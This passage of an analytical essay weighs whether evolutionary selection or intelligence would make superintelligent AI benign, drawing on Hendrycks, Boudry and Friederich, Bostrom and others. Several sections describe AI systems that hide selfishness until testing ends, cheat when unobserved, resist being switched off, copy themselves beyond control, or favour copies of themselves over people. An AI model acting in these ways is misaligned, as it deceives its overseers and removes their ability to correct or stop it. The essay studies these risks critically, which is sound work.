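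Our own existence makes it harder to infer a push from the history of life. Suppose that on one theory, a strong push takes life all the way to thinking beings on nine out of ten planets where life begins, and on another, with no push, this happens on one planet in a million. Under both theories, all thinking beings who look back at their planet's history will find that the necessary steps took place. Observing that our ancestors took those steps therefore has a probability of 1 either way, and doesn't by itself favour either theory. Some philosophers disagree because they think our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This principle would favour a strong push, but it is controversial.

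The problem is worst for the steps that our own ancestors had to take. We would still be here to ask the question if ants had stayed solitary or kelp had never evolved many-celled bodies, so the evolution of ant colonies and many-celled kelp is better evidence of what selection tends to produce. The repeated origins of many-celled life and of animal colonies therefore count for more than the origin of the chromosome or the complex cell, even though they depended on those earlier steps.

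Evidence about life on other planets would help to settle the question, as Stewart recognises by making predictions about it. If astronomers found many planets where life had stayed single-celled for billions of years, a strong general push toward larger cooperative wholes would look unlikely. Finding multicellular life that had evolved independently on even one other planet would make such a push more credible, but we would still need to learn how those organisms treated one another.

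## Would selection shape artificial intelligence, and toward what?

Even if selection did push life on Earth toward larger cooperative wholes, this would matter for superintelligence only if the same drive acted on machines, as premise 3 claims. For selection to make AI benign, AI systems would have to compete with one another, and the ones that treated people well would have to win. Writers who have considered whether this is likely share most of their evolutionary theory but reach opposite conclusions.

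### The conditions for selection

Natural selection can occur without DNA. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI will meet all three. He also co-wrote the paper from which Wright took his argument about the race to superintelligence.

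One of his examples from outside biology is the web browser. Early browsers differed, each version built on the one before, and users moved to the ones that worked best. Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

"AI" can mean several things here, and they don't all meet the conditions.

| | Do they vary? | Do successors resemble them? | Do some leave more successors? |
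| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models from competing companies | Yes | Yes, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods | Yes, because companies build on the models that succeed |
| Identical copies of one model | No | Yes, almost perfectly | It makes no difference, because the copies are all the same |
| Agents (a model with its own instructions, memory and tools) | Yes | Yes, when someone copies a set-up that works | Yes, because users keep the useful ones |

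The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, ask where new variation would come from. Cells make about one mistake per 100,000 letters when they copy DNA, and repair cuts this to no more than about one in ten billion. The remaining mistakes supply new variation for evolution. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so a model that only copied itself would hardly change. Engineers introduced most of the differences between today's AI systems.

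This matters for the direction of change, as the Price equation makes clear. Hendrycks relies on this equation because it describes how the average of any trait changes over a generation, whether or not genes are involved:

change in the average = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*wd*)/*W*

Here *z* is a system's score on some trait, *w* is the number of its successors, *W* is the average of *w*, and *d* is how far its successors' scores differ from its own. The first term represents selection, and its covariance, Cov, is positive if systems with high scores leave more successors. The second term represents changes between a system and its successors, and E is an average over all systems.

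Suppose half of all AI assistants correct users' mistakes (a score of 1) and half flatter users (a score of 0). Customers prefer flattery, so each flatterer has three successors and each candid assistant has one. *W* is 2 and the covariance is −0.5, so the first term is −0.25 and the candid share falls from 50% to 25%. If the customers were hospitals that checked the answers, they might prefer candor just as strongly, and the candid share would rise to 75%.

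If the customers who like flattery keep their preference but developers retrain half of the flatterers' successors to be candid, the second term becomes +0.375 and the candid share rises to 62.5%. This term is usually small in living things, because mutations rarely push a trait steadily in one direction, but it can be large in AI. So AI systems could meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still change in either direction, depending on what customers reward and what developers alter. Researchers could estimate the first term by scoring released models for a trait such as candour and checking whether the higher-scoring ones gain users.

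### Who does the choosing

Developers select among AI systems when they abandon one training run and build on another, and customers do so when they cancel one service and renew another. Both can shape AI without meaning to. Darwin wrote of "unconscious selection" by breeders, who changed a breed just by keeping the animals they liked best.

In an example from Hendrycks, one AI system is easy to switch off, while another handles so much of a company's daily work that switching it off would cause chaos. Managers who decide each case sensibly will sometimes switch off the first and almost never the second. After a few years, the systems left are the ones that are hard to switch off, even though nobody wanted that.

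Selection without human choice would require systems that copy themselves and compete for computing power or money. Computer viruses already copy themselves, but Boudry and Friederich count most of them as only a marginal case of natural selection because the copies don't vary.

### Partnership between people and machines

The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas makes the fullest hopeful case in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He thinks that AI belongs on the list of major evolutionary transitions. He argues that others have happened since the last one on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list. Farming made people, crops and animals depend on one another. Cities added machines and a finer division of labour, and steam engines gave people a new source of energy, much as mitochondria did for cells.

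Each of these steps made people more powerful together and less able to manage alone. A member of the Pirahã people of the Amazon can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with baskets of food, while most New Yorkers would starve. He sees AI as the next partnership. Until the 2020s all complex thinking happened in brains, and now machines do some of it too. These machines learned from what people wrote, so he doesn't regard them as strangers and calls them distillations of our collective intelligence.

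Agüera y Arcas has two main reasons for not fearing AI systems. The first is that they depend on people, wheat, cows and human culture even more than people do, and have no reason to steal our food or our partners. The second is that he thinks dominance hierarchies help aggressive animals of the same species avoid constant fights, so we shouldn't expect one between ourselves and machines.

His other reason is that intelligence doesn't consist of maximising a single quantity. A mind that always moved toward a higher value of one number couldn't go in a circle, just as a walker who only goes uphill can't return to the starting point. But in 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people's preferences sometimes do go in a circle, so that they prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. Living things also have to balance many needs, such as food, rest and warmth, and too much of any of them is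 harmful. Agüera y Arcas concludes that the best-known story of AI disaster, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips, is based on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

He therefore thinks an unfriendly superintelligence deserves more attention than a giant asteroid but far less than nuclear weapons or climate change. He takes other dangers of AI more seriously, including mass surveillance and the loss of paid work, and wants companies and countries to agree not to compete in certain ways.

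The dependence is real today but may not last, since Agüera y Arcas himself expects robots to take on a huge range of physical work soon. Tversky's result is a good reason to doubt that evolved creatures maximise one number, but a creature can do terrible damage without a single overriding goal. People have wiped out many species, mostly while trying to get food or land.

Some of his own examples count against the idea that joining a successful partnership is good for the members. He cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argues that farming damaged most people's health and freedom for thousands of years even as it let their numbers grow. He also remarks that nobody thinks battery chickens are big winners just because there are so many of them. He expects that there will probably be recognisable humans in ten thousand years, if we don't make a mess of things, but none in ten million.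 Few mammal species last that long, so this forecast isn't especially alarming, but he does not promise that the partnership will preserve us.

### From evolution straight to goodness

Stefan Pernar argues that selfishness doesn't last. Pernar (2013), in *The future of human evolution revisited 2.0*, is replying to a 2004 paper, evidently Bostrom's, which warned that unguided evolution might do away with much of what people value. Pernar lists findings from very different fields:

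- In a laboratory experiment, sets of RNA molecules that helped one another to form outcompeted selfish molecules when researchers mixed the two.
- Parasites that pass from parent to child tend to become milder, because they spread only if their host has offspring.
- In a computer simulation, 50 artificial brains played cooperation games, and the better players had more offspring. Over 50,000 generations, intelligence rose along with cooperation.
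- Biologists at Michigan State University used game theory to argue that some selfish strategies win for a while against certain opponents but cannot last.

He concludes that selfishness is a harbinger of death and that evolution leads toward cooperation and "oneness."

These findings describe creatures that repeatedly meet their own kind or depend on their partners. The parasites show how much this matters. A parasite that passes from parent to child spreads less if it harms the family it lives in, but one that jumps between strangers, as cholera does through water, can kill its host and still spread. An AI system would be like the first kind if it spread only when its users prospered, and like the second if it could move on to new users, or do without any, after harming the old ones. Pernar writes about evolution in general and never considers which of these would be true of machines.

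John Smart, whose Centauri Dreams essay came up earlier, thinks the universe may develop like an embryo, which grows in a fairly predictable way into an adult that is steadier than a child. He thinks that networks, rather than individuals or groups, advance over time. Human networks have become less violent, he argues, because a hidden ethics and empathy holds them together and grows with their complexity. He expects machines to form far more complex networks, and therefore to be more ethical and empathic than biological life could ever be. He admits that there is little science to prove or disprove this.

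An embryo develops reliably because selection has tested its kind of development on countless earlier embryos. Nobody has seen even one civilisation grow to maturity, so we don't know that ours is following a plan. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the West took more than a thousand years to recover after the Western Roman Empire collapsed. Smart replied that climate change is serious but does not threaten human survival, which leaves open whether his networks can go backwards. Basava did not find more restraint in the wars of more complex societies, which also counts against Smart.

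Both Pernar and Smart rely on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over thousands of years. Pinker himself says the decline is not guaranteed to continue.

### The same theory and selfish machines

Hendrycks expects competition to produce AI that harms people. He describes an economy in which many companies use AI agents, at first for emails and advertising and later for strategy and hiring. The agents make few mistakes, so companies check them less. Those that keep checking everything are slower and lose business. One company may tell its agent "don't break the law" while a rival tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law." The second agent can do everything the first can and has a few more options, so in the long run it earns more, and other companies copy it.

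On this account, a system would be more likely to spread if it were useful, seemed useful, were hard to switch off, or gathered power and resources. People want only the useful systems, but buyers can't easily tell them from those that just seem useful. When a system knows more than its users, they reward it for saying what they already believe.

Military competition could be worse than market competition. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving AI more control over weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, but that refusing means certain defeat. They may accept that risk, and their opponents can make the same calculation, so both sides could knowingly take a risk that neither wanted.

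He also goes through the ways in which evolution produces cooperation and argues that they would leave humans out. Reciprocity works only between parties who can repay each other. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them, and we may have little to offer a superintelligence. Family ties work according to Hamilton's rule, by which a gene for helping a relative spreads if

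*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is ½, so it pays to give up 1 if the sibling gains more than 2. Between a person and a machine *r* is effectively zero, and no benefit is large enough. But two copies of the same AI have an *r* of 1, so they should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. If the rule applies to machines at all, it predicts that they would favour each other.

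Hendrycks doesn't expect competition between groups to help either, because groups made up only of AIs would beat groups of AIs and humans once AIs were better than humans at everything. He compares the mixed groups to a jury of adults and toddlers, which would not be wiser than a single expert, as juries often are.

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas makes a similar case. People die and can't manage alone, which is partly why selection favoured those who loved their children and stood by their friends. A program can run indefinitely and copy itself instead of finding allies, so he sees no reason for selection to give it the same feelings.

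Hendrycks calls any behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of humans, whatever the system intends. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, goes further and counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. By this definition, some existing AI is selfish, as some steam engines were. But a system that is selfish only in this sense won't necessarily deceive anyone or resist being switched off, so those dangers need separate evidence.

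### Wolves, dogs and AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too. Puppies differ, they resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Selection makes animals selfish when it is blind, meaning that nobody is choosing with a purpose. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, but his three conditions also cover deliberate selection.

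AI differs from a wild species in other ways too. Developers borrow ideas from their competitors, so a new model has many "parents" from different lines of descent. They also make large changes at once, with some idea of what the changes will do. Boudry and Friederich see this as evolution guided in large part by foresight.

They don't claim that a domesticated AI would be safe. "Domesticated" means only that people control reproduction. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethal efficiency while keeping full control of which systems it built. AI systems now write much of the code that goes into their successors, but people still decide which models to train and release, so AI remains domesticated by this definition.

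The strongest objection to the comparison with dog breeding is that breeders can see whether a dog bites, while an AI system that understood how its developers were testing it could behave well until the tests were over. Boudry and Friederich answer that this is nearly circular, because a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish. For natural selection to have produced that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers ever noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

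Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 systems, 90 are docile, 8 are openly selfish and 2 are selfish but hide it. The developers' tests remove the 8, which cuts the selfish share from 10% to about 2%, but every selfish system that remains is a good liar. The liars stay at about 2% if they have no advantage, but if they earn more by cheating when no one is looking, and so leave twice as many successors as the docile systems, they become the majority after six generations. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether hidden cheating gives systems an advantage and whether the tests improve faster than the cheating does. Hendrycks's point about agents that avoid getting caught suggests that hidden cheating could give them one.

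Another argument for worrying about deceptive AI avoids the circle. A system could hide its intentions to protect any goal that its developers would want to change, whether or not the goal was selfish. This argument doesn't depend on natural selection, and Boudry and Friederich mention it but leave it aside. Deceptive AI could therefore be a serious danger even if their reply to Hendrycks is entirely correct.

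Competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich's main example is aviation, which has become much safer even though airlines compete hard. Passengers avoid airlines they don't trust, and regulators enforce common standards. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, an inquiry found serious security failures, and the legal costs helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced.

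Airline passengers have a strong incentive to care about safety because they are on the plane, but many of the people a careless AI could hurt would never have bought it. A company whose AI agent wins contracts by cheating competitors may be very happy with it. Customers won't punish this kind of harm, so laws would have to make the company pay for it, as Stewart's theory also suggests.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aeroplanes, since it can fail in many more ways and its makers don't fully understand how it works. They compare the makers to plant breeders who knew nothing about genes and usually succeeded, but sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. A breeder could throw the potatoes away and start again, but people might not be able to do that with a superintelligence.

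If the domestication argument succeeds, it also undermines the hopeful version of premise 3. Dogs became gentle because people wanted gentle dogs, not because of the trend that turned cells into animals, and breeders who wanted vicious dogs got them. To the extent that developers control what AI becomes, we can learn more about it from their aims, their methods and the laws they work under than from the history of life.

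### Systems that copy themselves

A domestic animal that escapes and breeds on its own "goes feral," and blind selection takes over again. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that something similar would be very dangerous in AI. If systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, those that resisted being switched off would survive. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes more robots.

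Escaping wouldn't be enough to start this process. Selection can't act on identical copies, so the systems would also have to change as they spread. An intelligent system might prevent such changes to protect its goals, or it might choose which changes to make. Boudry and Friederich think it would more likely choose its own changes than return to blind evolution, and ask why a superintelligence would rely on such a clumsy process when it could design its own successors.

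Foresight makes the process less like the natural selection that produced lions and parasites, but the system would choose successors by its own standards. It would design successors that were obedient and harmless, or ones that were good at getting more computing power, depending on what it wanted. Whether people benefited would depend on whether it already cared about them.

Machines could also domesticate people. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Many dogs live comfortably, but their owners decide where they live and whether they have puppies. A superintelligence that kept people this way would not be benign, because it would not leave them free.

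### A single dominant system

The argument so far depends on there being many AI systems. Hendrycks argues that there will be, because companies, armies and individuals want different things and because progress comes in steps that competitors can follow. He adds that a varied group of AI systems usually makes better decisions than a single one. In 2026 several companies have systems of similar ability, as he would expect.

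Competition between AI systems might end because one of them wins. If two systems start with equal resources, and one doubles its resources every six months while the other doubles them every year, then after five years the first will have 1,024 times what it started with and the second will have 32 times. The first will then control about 97% of their combined resources.

Selection between systems would then stop, as Stewart says it does for a single global organisation. However the dominant system treated people, no kinder or more ruthless rival could displace it. This removes both the hopeful selection argument and Hendrycks's argument, which is why Boudry and Friederich say that blind selection isn't the main worry if one system rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. The system's behaviour would depend on the goals it had when it pulled ahead. Earlier competition could have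 influenced those goals, but nothing would correct them afterwards.

Selection could still act inside the dominant system if the system delegated work to many agents. Hendrycks notes that parts often work against the whole, as when gut bacteria that normally aid digestion multiply out of control after antibiotics. Like Stewart's managers, the system would then gain by suppressing agents that cheated. This might be easier if the agents were identical copies, because they would have little to gain from cheating one another, like the cloned cells in a snowflake yeast cluster. Either way, the agents would be cooperating with one another and with the system, and that cooperation wouldn't have to include people.

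To avoid a single ruler, Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a large group of AI systems that join forces against any one that tries to seize power. He compares it to bands of humans resisting bullies. He admits that it works only as long as no system is stronger than all the others combined, so people would have to build it while power was still spread out.

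## The orthogonality thesis and what it rules out

If one AI system ends up with no rivals, humanity's fate depends on its goals. Some people aren't worried by this because they expect a superintelligence to conclude on its own that cooperation is best. The best-known argument against this view is the orthogonality thesis.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal." He pictures possible minds as points on a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so a mind's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

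Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." This is narrower than wisdom, and a person who plans a robbery brilliantly is intelligent in this sense. The words "more or less" in his thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't store a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong's longer defence of the thesis, also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

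Bostrom bases part of his case on David Hume's view that beliefs can't make anyone act without a desire. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. On this view, learning that cooperation is best wouldn't motivate a mind that had no desire to do what is best. Bostrom's thesis could still hold if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because a strong enough desire for something else could override those beliefs, or a very intelligent mind might never form them.

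Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays, and that skill is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

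Bostrom argues that an alien that evolved would probably care about food, injury and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind needn't care about any of this, and its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. So Bostrom can accept much of what Heylighen and Stewart say about how evolution shapes motives. He thinks those motives come from a creature's history rather than its intelligence, so an intelligent machine without that history could lack them.

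### Possible, easy or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Content | What would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | A highly intelligent mind could have almost any final goal. | Intelligence doesn't guarantee that a mind will treat people well. |
| Ease | People could readily build such a mind with almost any goal they chose. | The outcome depends mostly on what the builders choose. |
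| Independence | Among the minds people will actually build, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. | Intelligence isn't even a weak reason to expect good treatment. |

Bostrom argues for the possibility claim. In a footnote, he says it doesn't follow that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy, since people who knew how to make a machine intelligent might still not know how to give it a goal such as respect for humans. He does think a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

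Armstrong goes further and argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with almost any goal. One of his reasons is how much humans vary. They include saints, serial killers and people who torture others for fun. He thinks people could build an AI with any goal a human has ever had, and could then use training to push it to extremes.

Neither of them shows that intelligence and good will are independent. A very tall person can have tiny feet, but tall people usually have big feet. Intelligence and good will could be related in the same way.

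Recent statements of the thesis vary in strength. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says only that training a very capable AI "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls intelligence and final goals "logically independent". This is still a claim about what is possible, though a reader could take it to mean that the two are unrelated in practice. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI built with current methods could end up with a huge variety of goals that researchers can't easily predict or shape. This may be true, but it is a claim about today's training methods, and arguments about possible minds can't establish it.

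The possibility claim refutes the view that intelligence must bring benevolence, but not the weaker view that intelligence tends to cooperate if it evolved or was trained on human writing. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the arguments from evolution and training. It grants that a superintelligence could in principle have any goal, but calls the thesis almost certainly wrong as a prediction about one descended from language models, partly on the grounds that complex systems tend to settle into cooperation. Parasitism has evolved many times, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

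Even a strong tendency for superintelligences to be well disposed might not be enough. Suppose people build ten, each with an independent 95% chance of being well disposed. The chance that all ten are well disposed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one isn't, and a lot then depends on whether the others could restrain it.

Armstrong adds that designers could try to prevent this convergence. If every superintelligence came to hold the same morality, that would include those whose makers wanted something else and used every trick they knew to prevent it. He quotes an online commenter who wondered how strong a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

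### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom introduced in 2003. It is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it runs its factory well. Then it acquires more steel and more factories, because they would let it make more paperclips. It also makes sure people can't switch it off, because then there would be fewer paperclips. Eventually it notices that cities, farmland and human bodies are made of atoms it could use. It does all this without hating anyone. The paperclips stand for any goal that leaves people out, and nobody expects a company to build exactly this machine.

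Such a machine could know the whole history of cooperation, from the first cells to the European Union, and explain better than any biologist why free riders ruin groups and how groups have stopped them. The insight route requires this knowledge to change what the machine wants, and it is hard to see how it would. The machine would judge a change to its goal, like everything else, by the number of paperclips that would result. If it expects to make 1,000 tonnes by keeping its goal and 600 tonnes by coming to value human welfare as well, it will keep its goal.

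Bostrom expects most agents with settled final goals to try to keep those goals from changing, a motive he calls goal-content integrity. People have a similar motive. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them care about stamps instead of their children, even if they knew they would be perfectly happy collecting stamps.

### Cooperating as a means

A mind that doesn't value cooperation for its own sake can still pursue it as an instrumental goal, a means to something else. A paperclip maximiser could buy steel from people, pay on time and honour its contracts, as long as this produced more paperclips than the alternatives. Its partners might see no difference between it and a benevolent machine until cheating them would produce more paperclips.

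Bostrom describes how keeping promises could change from a means into a final goal. Suppose a machine can make 100 tonnes of paperclips alone, or 150 if a supplier delivers steel and the machine pays for it afterwards. If it takes the steel and doesn't pay, it can make 180. A supplier who can see what the machine wants will expect it to cheat and won't deliver, so the machine makes only 100. But if the machine rewrites itself so that keeping its promises is one of its final goals, and lets the supplier check this, the supplier delivers and the machine makes 150. A machine that cares only about paperclips therefore has a reason to give itself this second goal.

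This is a real exception to goal-content integrity, and it shows that a clever mind can acquire a cooperative final goal by reasoning. But it's quite narrow, because the machine must need the supplier, and the supplier must be able to inspect the machine's goals, which people can't yet do reliably with AI systems. A machine that keeps every promise can also avoid making any to people.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine three ways greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour. A more intelligent mind might benefit from behaving well, develop a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They consider each insufficient or unlikely unless designers work to bring it about.

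People sometimes begin by behaving well for a reward and end up caring about others. An article on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, argues that a powerful AI probably would not do the same, because changing its goals would usually make it less likely to achieve the ones it has. This argument is convincing for a mind that already has a settled goal and can protect it, but less so for a system still in training, which may not have one. If a superintelligence does come to care about people, the cause is more likely to be its early training than its later reflection.

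### Two senses of intelligence

The paperclip maximiser illustrates the usual case for existential risk from AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that a superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They find both premises plausible, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

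In the premise about control, "intelligence" means general intelligence like our own, but much greater. In the premise about goals, it means skill at reaching a goal set by someone else. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman in the second sense and threatens nobody, because it can't think about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that could do this wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go is worth so much.

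They illustrate this with a list of thoughts that a much improved AlphaGo might have. In the usual disaster scenario, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, but it apparently can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They consider the line between these two kinds of thought arbitrary.

In the 2024 philosophy paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung argues that the ability to reason about morality doesn't guarantee moral goals. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about morality. It might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

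In a LessWrong post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon and his supervisor Müller invited criticism of their paper. One commenter made a similar point by asking readers to imagine being in a simulation where no one else is real, and where everyone they love will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. They would understand all the thoughts about honour and promises, and would still bribe white's opponent. Another commenter offered AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a mathematical design for an ideal agent that would pursue any goal put into it, but it needs far too much computing power to build. The reply, which Cannon and Müller endorsed, was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. This is a fair reply to the charge that reasoning leaves goals unchanged, but a version of AIXI that needed much less computing power might be very dangerous without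 ever reflecting on its goals.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to accept because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. His better suggestion is that an AI system's goals may come from a part of its training that has little to do with its reasoning, which may not be true of human goals. A defender of orthogonality could also say that hunger strikers already cared about their cause, so reflection changed the order of their desires without creating a new one. The disagreement comes down to whether thinking can ever produce a final goal that doesn't come from an earlier one.

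None of this depends on evolution, and it would not make a reflective superintelligence safe. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments, for instance within an evolutionary framework, that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't endorse that conclusion, but a superintelligence that thinks freely about ethics might.

### Whether a clever mind would find moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it would discover mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) distinguishes this from another way AI could come to share our values, which is to adopt the morality that evolution gave humans. Only this second way depends on evolution.

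Dung reconstructs the realist argument from the work of the mathematician Olle Häggström. The argument needs three claims: there are moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The last claim is called moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned toward realism and about 41% toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the true share smaller.

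His reply is that internalism wouldn't protect anyone even if it were true. Internalists don't deny that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and give good advice without ever feeling any pull to behave well. They say that such a professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, but describing it that way wouldn't stop it.

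Bostrom argues that even if nobody could fully grasp the moral facts without being moved by them, a mind could be extremely good at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

These replies rebut the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but not the claim that it probably would be. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely tied to learning to respond to its other features. If so, general intelligence would bring moral ability by default. In a summary of his paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is some evidence that intelligence and morality are correlated in humans. But those scientists had all inherited human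 social instincts, and a machine might lack them.

Moral truth might also be bad for us. According to *Against Coercion*, an AI that discovered moral truth would follow it whether or not its designers wanted that. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) predicts that a superintelligence's ethics will inevitably diverge from ours, partly because it could simulate the senses and minds of other species and draw on those too. This prediction is nearly true by definition, since the paper treats an ethics that humans can't understand as a sign that superintelligence has arrived. Still, a moral realist can't rule out such a divergence, because a mind that gave full weight to the interests of chickens might think very badly of people.

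### Feeling other people's pain

Pearce argues that fully understanding what others feel entails caring about it. He thinks that ordinary measures of intelligence leave out the ability to represent others' feelings. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a far stronger form of this ability, which would feel everyone's pain as its own and so couldn't wantonly hurt anyone. On his view, a sociopath who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care has failed to grasp a fact about the world. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Pearce in connection with the strongest forms of moral realism, which would contradict Bostrom's thesis.

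A reader of Pearce's essay objected that people feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and others, and a superintelligence might model others differently. Another commenter defended Pearce but conceded that an AI without feelings could still take over the world. That concession leaves Pearce's argument with little bearing on whether superintelligence would be benign, because a machine could far exceed human ability in nearly every field without being "full-spectrum" and be just as dangerous.

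Pearce's argument doesn't support the idea that evolution leads to benevolence either. He believes that for hundreds of millions of years selection has favoured the illusion that the world revolves around oneself, and that we will need technology to cure it. He also says that a full-spectrum superintelligence might turn your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", which you might not have chosen.

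### Values learned from people

Heylighen's objection relies on evolution more than the others do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) develops his older view that workable values need a history behind them. Living things have values because they must keep themselves alive, and evolution has given them internal substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. An animal has many such checks, which often conflict, and it doesn't add them up into a single score.

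These checks also guide an animal's attention, and Heylighen thinks every mind needs something similar. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of knowing what to ignore. Heylighen argues that a mind guided only by the goal of making paperclips would be overwhelmed by possibilities long before it could conquer anyone.

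He thinks language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing, which mixes knowledge with values. He argues that a model asked to plan a paperclip factory will look for plausible next steps, and that there is zero probability it will propose human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these systems.

Heylighen's chess example counts against him. Chess programs beat every human while pursuing a single goal, and they do it without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, because they have a good sense of which moves are promising. A mind does need a sense of what is relevant, but relevance to its own goal may be enough. A paperclip maximiser would also only need a plan that was better than people's plans for stopping it, not the best possible one. Heylighen can answer that chess has fixed rules and the real world doesn't, and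 nobody has built a system that handles the open world well with one narrow goal.

Heylighen also relies on the claim that published writing mostly condemns crime. That is true, but published writing also includes crime novels, histories of war and accounts of successful frauds, and a model learns to continue those too. He accepts that developers still need to train models to refuse harmful requests, and that users can sometimes get around this training.

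The paper is an even bigger problem for the selection route, because it contradicts premise 3. Heylighen's reason for not fearing AI is that natural selection hasn't shaped it. He still holds that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars and power struggles to drives that evolved under competition. Users select AI for usefulness, so he expects it to be submissive, and he worries more that it will flatter people. If he is right, machines can pick up some of our evolved cooperation from our writing, but the process that produced that cooperation doesn't act on them, and we should be glad of that.

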